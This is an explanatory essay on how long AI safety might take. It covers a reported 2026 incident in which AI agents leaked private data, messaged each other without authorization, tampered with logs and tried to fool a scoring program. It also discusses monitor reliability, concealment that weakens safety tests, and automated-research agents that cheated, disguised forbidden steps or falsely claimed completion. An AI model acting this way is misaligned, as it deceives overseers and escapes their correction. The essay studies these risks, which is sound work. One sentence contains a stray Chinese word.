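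Outsiders had less power to investigate than they do after a plane crash. In July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the failure. OpenAI then let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) says they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the first notes in May. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

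A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the terms OpenAI had set. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. METR has since called for deeper inquiries, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the developer's fixes would remove that cause.

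People can draw the wrong lesson from an accident. When overhead wires killed people in New York in the 1880s, Edison argued for banning alternating current, which his competitors sold. The more useful response was to bury the wires, whatever current they carried. A safety measure can even add to the danger. After the *Titanic* sank, new rules required ships to carry more lifeboats. The extra weight helped capsize the *Eastland*, an unstable passenger ship, in Chicago in 1915, killing 844 people.

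### If the first serious failure is the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think the number of attempts matters more than the number of years. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the book's website, says that humanity could probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. It says that even three hundred years of theory would very likely end in the wrong answer if nobody could see what happens when AI becomes radically smarter.

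Neither number comes from a calculation. The argument is that scientists often agree on something false until evidence changes their minds. The site's example is the old belief that the Sun goes around the Earth, which gave way after Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. The site also wrongly says that scholars had rejected Copernicus by the year 500, almost a thousand years before he was born. Astronomers only lost time by being wrong, but if researchers held a false theory about controlling a superhuman AI, they might not find out until it had already taken over.

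Theory has sometimes been enough to answer safety questions in advance. Before testing an atomic bomb, physicists worked out that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and they knew why a reactor would be controllable before they built one. They could do this because they had a good theory of how neutrons and nuclei behave and could measure most of the quantities it required. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's aims change as it becomes more capable. The claim about three hundred years is therefore too sweeping about science in general, but more plausible about AI as researchers understand it today.

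Engineers sometimes build things that must work the first time. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how former colleagues built a sensor that worked on its first real attempt inside the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor should do and what conditions it would face. They had a model that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, and they compared that model with detailed measurements from heat, vibration and radiation tests to check for anything they had left out.

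Byrnes thinks developers need the methods of safety engineering for powerful AI and have no idea how to apply them. Suppose a company asks an AI to found and run an innovative business for years. Nobody can write down what it should do each day, because its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of. Some safety engineers recommend listing what it must never do instead, but Byrnes replies that a capable system might find gaps in any such list. Telling it to obey the spirit of the list avoids the gaps, but developers don't know how to make sure it obeys.

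More testing helps only in the conditions tested. As a rule of thumb, if a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below

3 ÷ n

Showing that an AI fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million tasks in a row without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but may fail completely at speed in cold rain. He says that language models can be very reliable at a particular task, but that nobody has built one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

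One reader replied that making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks would still be a large part of the solution. Another pointed out that a data center would run many AIs, which could check one another, and that engineers know how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Three monitors that each miss one attack in a hundred would all miss the same attack only one time in a million if their mistakes were independent, but one time in a hundred if they were copies of one model with the same blind spot. The July agents give some support to both sides. A few refused to join in or tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code, then went ahead once another agent posted permission.

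### Whether warnings carry over to stronger systems

Some researchers think developers will have many more chances to learn. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He says developers can fail at alignment many times "and still be OK". He argues that new models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors, so no single model is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise says safeguards can evolve with the models.

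Researchers can also cause failures on purpose, by training a model to misbehave in a limited way and then seeing which methods detect or correct the misbehavior. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, values these models because they let researchers make repeated attempts. The Comet investigators did something similar when they tested a cabin in a water tank, where it could burst without killing anyone. The method is most useful if the deliberate fault resembles the ones that arise by accident.

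Byrnes doubts that gradual progress solves the problem, because the final step still takes AI into conditions that nobody could test safely. He says someone worried that a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere would learn little by first exploding one a tenth as powerful. That is true if they observe only whether the air catches fire, but small steps can be very informative if scientists know what to measure. In 1942 Fermi's group counted neutrons as they added layers to their reactor, and used the trend to predict when the reaction would sustain itself.

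AI developers have a few measurements that might serve the same purpose. OpenAI found that unauthorized messages between agents became more common over the course of a training run that helped produce the model behind the July attack. It would have seen the problem growing if it had been tracking that rate. But Fermi had a theory of how neutron counts should behave near the critical point, and developers have no such theory for unauthorized messages. Agents could also hide their messages from developers, a problem Fermi didn't face with neutrons.

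The July investigators had a large advantage in being able to read the agents' reasoning. Even so, the agents tried to tamper with logs while working out how to fool the scoring program, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. If a system were better at hiding its behavior than its overseers were at finding it, a clean record would mean much less. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is safe, a safe system always passes inspection, and an unsafe one passes with probability h. After a pass,

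chance that it is safe = 1 ÷ (1 + h)

Suppose an AI system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and safe systems always pass a safety test. If unsafe systems pass 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe to 91 percent. If unsafe systems pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to 53 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show how developers could learn less from each test as AI gets better at concealment.

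Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They say that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's inner workings, and that outside defenses such as better computer security would limit the harm from a system that fooled them. Leike is less confident that present success will last. He told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability.

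The July breach cannot settle this disagreement. The agents acted faster than their overseers, and the right people did not notice for weeks, but humans could still reconstruct what the agents had done and begin repairs. The breach is evidence that developers can learn from such a failure, though more slowly than they should. It did not involve a system that understood its overseers' methods better than they did and could hide its actions from them.

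Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally saw the attack as a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people get. If she is right, preventing a repeat of the July breach will not be enough. OpenAI says it is looking for general methods that would also work against kinds of misbehavior it has not yet seen.

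## Whether AI can shorten the work of making AI safe

People may hand over more of the research on AI safety to AI as it improves, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a leading plan for aligning superhuman AI. If the plan works, it is the strongest reason to give less weight to how long earlier technologies took to make safe, because technologies such as airliners could not do research on their own safety.

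### How much time a speed-up saves

Suppose a job would take people T years, and AI does a share f of it s times faster. The rest takes as long as before:

new time = T × (1 − f + f/s)

The时间 saved by AI is limited by the part of the job it can't speed up, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI works ten times as fast as people, a 30-year job takes 13.8 years when AI does 60 percent of it and 5.7 years when it does 90 percent. The table shows the same calculation for two medians from past technologies: 36 years from use to control, and 70 years from discovery to control.

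| Share of the work AI does ten times faster | 30 years become | 36 years become | 70 years become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13.8 | 16.6 | 32.2 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 |

As AI speeds up its share of the work, the rest comes to account for most of the time. With a tenfold speed-up on 60 percent of the work, the 30-year job would take 13.8 years. Doing that 60 percent instantly would save only another 1.8 years, while raising the share to 90 percent at the same tenfold speed-up would save another 8.1.

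Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The formula assumes the total amount of work stays the same. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can take more work but less calendar time, because many contributors can work in parallel and share their results. Thousands of AI agents could therefore shorten a project even if each were no faster than a person. They would help much less with steps that must be done in order.

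### What resists speeding up

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several limits on how fast science can advance. Cells and animals grow at their own pace however clever the biologist is. Some questions lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits also slow progress, and the laws of physics can't be broken. Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, partly because it would find ways around some of these limits, such as laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

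That forecast implies that AI would make the work about ten times faster overall. According to the formula, this is possible only if AI can speed up at least nine-tenths of the work, no matter how fast it does that part. Amodei was writing about biology and medicine, but safety research has similar limits.

Part of the work is waiting for evidence, which took about four of the eleven years between CRISPR's demonstration and its first approved treatment. AI experiments are usually much quicker, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see a rare failure. Experiments also use scarce computing power. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully,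 but they would still have to run them.

Judging whether a result is right may be harder to speed up. To make a model more capable, developers can train it, score it on a test and adjust the training. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that nobody can safely score alignment this way. The real test would be to give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it did. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about behavior that matters more.

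AI systems doing research could get these judgments wrong without intending to deceive. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Current errors are often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and another in which, 29 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. They expect errors to become harder to spot as the work becomes more complex.

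Adding up many results creates a further problem, because AI researchers that share the same training may share the same mistakes. Suppose the chance that a new system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own starts at one in two. Ten AI-written papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to

1 ÷ (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on one shared assumption and are really worth only one paper, it falls only to one in three. The numbers are invented, but a developer who made this mistake could release a dangerous system after checking every paper and finding no error in any of them.

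Human scientists make shared mistakes too, and later evidence usually corrects them. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI safety can rely on such correction, because people might deploy a dangerous system on the basis of the mistake before the evidence arrives.

AI may also do little to speed up agreement between institutions. Faster research would not obviously have shortened the 22 years between the first American proposal for international control of nuclear technology and the 1968 treaty. AI could draft a treaty in minutes or design better ways to check compliance, but rival governments would still have to accept the terms.

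### What AI researchers managed in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on the part of safety research that is easiest to measure. The study covered ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, telling users what they want to hear and giving in to requests for harmful help. For each kind, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the problem out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

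The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed. A model that improved from 40 to 70 percent on a test, for example, would have closed half the gap. The agents had to improve the model on three to five tests at once, and the overall score fell to zero if any test showed no improvement.

In all ten cases the top method also improved the model's behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two later runs on the model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the full system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

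For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a fair contest. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents' low cost may matter more than their better results, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers.

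Another experiment came closer to the plan of having one AI align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

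Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised forbidden steps to get them past a reviewer. The monitors were also AI systems, and the count leaves out any cheating they missed.

These results are largely self-reported. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and the agents were Anthropic's models. The tests cover only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a test.

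Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

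The agents did nearly all the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgment was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether those ideas would work. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

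Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Most of the team came from universities and public institutes rather than AI companies, but it included Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already argued that AI will change the world slowly. These are reasons for caution, but repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

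The same Claude model did well in one study and badly in the other, probably because only the first provided a score for every attempt. AI safety needs both work with such scores and work without them. Suppose a job takes 30 years, a third of it spent choosing questions and judging the answers. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the job still takes 12 years.

### How far AI is speeding up its own development

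The share of AI research that AI can do has been rising quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Claude either collaborated with people on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but did not handle any of the measured areas entirely by itself.

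Anthropic compiled the index, another self-reported figure, from internal records that include staff messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The 26 percent figure also measures only how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did that share of a 30-year job ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, the job would still take about 23 years. The saving could be larger, because AI also helps people do the rest faster.

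Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better AI, but each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if

return to research × boost to research from better AI × boost to AI from better algorithms > 1

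They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart on it. On that scale the boost from better algorithms is about 6.5. The boost to research therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

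The best available estimate is lower. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 percent a point. To reach the 15 percent threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

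Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. It relies on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity, which the researchers think are very likely too high. The real figure may therefore be well below 9 percent, but it seems to be growing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. Limited computing power could slow the process again, and so could running out of possible improvements, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

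Even below that threshold, AI can bring powerful systems forward by years. That affects how useful faster safety research would be.

### Two clocks

AI that speeds up safety research can also speed up research on making AI more capable. In the table, people working without AI would need 15 years to build transformative AI and 30 years to learn to control it, and AI does part of each job ten times faster.

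| Share of capability work sped up | Share of safety work sped up | Transformative AI arrives | Safe control arrives | Years of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 years | 30 years | 15 |
| 60% | 60% | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | 6.9 |
| 90% | 90% | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 2.9 |
| 90% | 60% | 2.9 years | 13.8 years | 11 |
| 60% | 90% | 6.9 years | 5.7 years | None |

Speeding up safety and capability research equally shortens the dangerous period but doesn't remove it, because AI still arrives before the work of making it safe is done. The shorter period may not be much safer. If AI kept improving at the new pace, it would change as much in those 2.9 years as it would have in 15 years at the old pace, and courts and regulators would have far less time to respond. For the safety work to be finished first, safety research has to speed up more than capability research.

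There are good reasons to expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability. Capability researchers usually get quick, reliable scores, which Chen and colleagues' agents also needed to do well. Bowkis and colleagues think judgments that are hard to check are more common in alignment research. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may lag because feedback is harder to get. Their warning is more credible because their agents succeeded, which gave them reason to emphasize how well automation worked.

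Developers can partly offset this by giving safety research more of the AI labor. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research computing for safety, compared with about 12 percent of the computing for AI-driven research. This is a small sign that Anthropic's AI-driven research is more focused on safety than its research as a whole, but about 88 percent of the AI-driven computing still went to other work. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people's time than on computing.

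Karnofsky suggested in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes) that developers might build AI with limits that make it fairly safe but still let it do a great deal of alignment research. Developers could also use the same AI to help build more powerful systems without those limits. It would make the world safer only if the leading developers used it mainly for safety until they knew how to control the more powerful systems. A company worried about its competitors would find that hard.

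### How hard the problem might be

The table's 30 years for safety is an assumption, and researchers disagree greatly about how much work is left. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo program, to P versus NP and then impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.

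Language models produced the following estimates of the effort involved. They are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Problem | Work, in person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, unsolved | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI safety, unsolved | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

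AI safety has probably had at least a tenth as much work as it took to make steam engines safe, and perhaps nearly as much as the highest estimate of that work. Few researchers would say AI safety is almost finished, so it is probably a harder problem than steam-engine safety. It has had less than 1 percent of the work that led to the Moon landings.

How much AI could help depends on which of these problems AI safety most resembles. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each did as much useful work as one person, they could match all the work on steam-engine safety in about a year, but would need more than a century to match the work on Apollo. A million such agents could match Apollo in under four years. These assumptions are generous because Kirgis and colleagues found that agents lacked the judgment of a good researcher.

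The P versus NP problem is different because solving it needs an idea that nobody has had. Mathematicians have spent less time on it than engineers spent on boilers, and adding thousands of average researchers might not help. If aligning superhuman AI needs a similar breakthrough, automating routine experiments would save little time. If alignment is impossible, no speed-up would help, and the only safe choice would be not to build superhuman AI.

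Recent experience has made some researchers more optimistic. In 2019 leading AI scientists were debating whether a machine could learn to understand human values. Language models now pick up much of that understanding from the text they train on. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, who directs a program at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January 2026. The lower estimate applies even if alignment research makes no further progress.

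But a model that understands human values will not necessarily act on them. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that developers would have to make AI millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that international coordination and much more safety research could bring it down to 7 percent.

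These percentages reflect both the difficulty of the problem and guesses about how people will behave, so they don't correspond directly to positions on Olah's scale. They do suggest that few of these researchers consider the problem trivial or impossible. If it is neither, AI safety could still take a few years or many decades.

### What slowing down would buy

If safety research is unlikely to catch up by itself, governments or companies could slow the development of more powerful systems. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favored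 relying on independent evaluators and advisers.

A slowdown of one or two years would be at most one-eighteenth of the 36-year median gap between use and control. If AI safety takes anywhere near as long as reactor or jet engine safety did, the slowdown would make little difference.

But two years could be worth much more if AI were already doing most of the safety research. If it did 90 percent of the work ten times faster, researchers would achieve as much in two years as people alone would in ten and a half. In the example where AI speeds up 90 percent of both safety and capability work, delaying capability work by two years would cut the dangerous period from 2.9 years to 0.9. If AI sped up only 60 percent of the safety work, the same delay would cut it from 11 years to 9.

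A delay should therefore improve safety most if it comes late in development, once AI systems are good at safety research but not yet powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Waiting for that moment would be risky because nobody knows how to recognize it. A slowdown also helps only if safety researchers keep working at full speed and can learn enough from weaker systems.

Karnofsky's rough odds suggest how much extra time might help. One of his hopes is that researchers will find a way to read an AI's internal workings well enough to detect deception. He expected them to manage at least a basic version if transformative AI was several decades away, but put the chance at about 50 percent if it was less than a decade away. On that view, two more years would improve the odds but would not come close to guaranteeing success.

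Getting everyone to slow down is the harder problem. Companies have briefly paused some training after incidents, but Anthropic argues that if one company stopped for longer, another would take the lead. It wants a system that would let developers in several countries slow down together and check that the others were doing the same. Governments would have to agree on this system before it could provide any extra time, and AI may do little to help them agree faster.

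Developers would also have to spend the extra time on safety, which the United States mostly failed to do with its four-year lead in nuclear weapons.
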